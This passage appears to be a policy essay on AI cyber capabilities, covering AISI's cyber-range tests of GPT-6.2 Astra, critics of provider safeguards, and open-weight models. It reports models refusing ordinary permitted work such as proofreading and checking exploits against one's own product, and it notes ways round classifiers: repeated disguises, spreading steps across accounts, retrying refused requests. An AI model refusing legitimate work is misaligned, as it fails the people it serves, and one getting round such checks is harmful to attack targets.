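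Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The five hours in the headline presumably refers to a fast run, since Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives a median of 15.4 hours and a cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of a high success rate, though a model with a 78% success rate would still succeed in all 12 runs about 5% of the time.

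The network was easier to attack than a well-defended real one. It had automated protection but nobody responding to alerts, and its software lacked the latest security updates. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. However, a larger budget or a human expert guiding the agent could improve the results, so the test may understate the danger. The network was small and had no cloud services, so the success rate may not carry over to a typical company.

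AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the safeguards need to block, but not whether they block it. To find out, AISI would have to repeat the test with the default safeguards on and have skilled people try to get around them.

A long attack gives the classifiers many chances to catch it. If an attack had 50 risky steps and a classifier had an independent 10% chance of stopping each one, the attack would succeed only about 0.5% of the time. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a disguise that gets past a classifier once will probably get past it again. An attacker can also spread the steps across several accounts.

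The results also show that the default safeguards hinder honest users. A small company that can't afford a penetration test might pay $168 for an agent to attack the company's network and report how it got in. With the safeguards on, neither Fable nor Astra is likely to do the whole job. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to AISI's findings by urging organisations to reassess their resilience, which many would find easier with the models AISI tested.

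### Critics and replies

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, calls the imbalance between attackers and defenders "increasingly frustrating". Hugging Face couldn't get hosted models to analyse an attack by OpenAI's agents, and when Willison asked Claude Fable 5 to proofread his article about it, he was passed to a weaker model. He writes that Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi 3 appear to have no such restrictions, and that users could probably train away any they do have. He thinks the safeguards may be making people less safe. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, similarly argues that restrictive models slow incident response while attackers work without constraints.

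The developer whose security fix Claude Code interrupted also complains about verification. According to ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), applicants to Anthropic's cyber programme must wait several business days, hand over an identity document and give up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. A large security firm can assign someone to handle the application, but the effort may not be worth it for a developer making a one-line fix. The wait also makes the programme useless to anyone who applies during an attack. The developer says the fallback model doesn't solve the problem, because it too resists requests to check whether a published exploit would work against their own product.

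Open-weight models are the strongest reason to doubt that the restrictions work, because a provider's classifiers and account limits can't restrict a model that someone runs on their own machine. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused to analyse compiled programs, but complied when testers tried again. According to its headline, the best open-weight models are about four months behind the frontier in cyber ability. AISI estimated a gap of 6 to 10 months in 2025.

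AISI argues that the gap between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time. If the strongest models go first to people who repair software, they can fix many flaws before open-weight models can exploit them. This is a good argument for restricting access temporarily, provided enough defenders are given access. The argument weakens as the gap closes, and a programme that takes months to reach small companies could use up most of the time it was meant to give them. AISI also warns that its estimate of the gap doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in ability that closed models made in April 2026.

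OpenAI conceded part of the criticism before Astra's launch, when it said it expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted and that they might interrupt legitimate work, including long jobs unrelated to security. It plans to reduce these interruptions and expand access. Anthropic can point to the drop in Fable's blocks and to Claude Security as signs that it is doing the same. Neither company's response helps defenders whom the safeguards block today, but both have a reasonable case for starting with strict filters and relaxing them later, because they can't take back an exploit once a model has provided it.

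Other critics object to private companies controlling access at all. *GPT 6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) sums up the market with "Everybody now has a model you're not allowed to use." OpenAI defined the "Critical" level of cyber risk, decided Astra had reached it, and chooses who may use the restricted abilities. It also competes with some of the companies that might want them.

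AISI's tests provide some outside evidence on the risk, but they don't check whether OpenAI chooses applicants fairly. Government control has its own problems. When the United States blocked both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Willison had the impression that officials hadn't understood the difference between them, although Fable was more likely to refuse to turn flaws into attacks. As a narrower remedy, the companies could publish their criteria and let an independent body hear appeals from defenders they reject.
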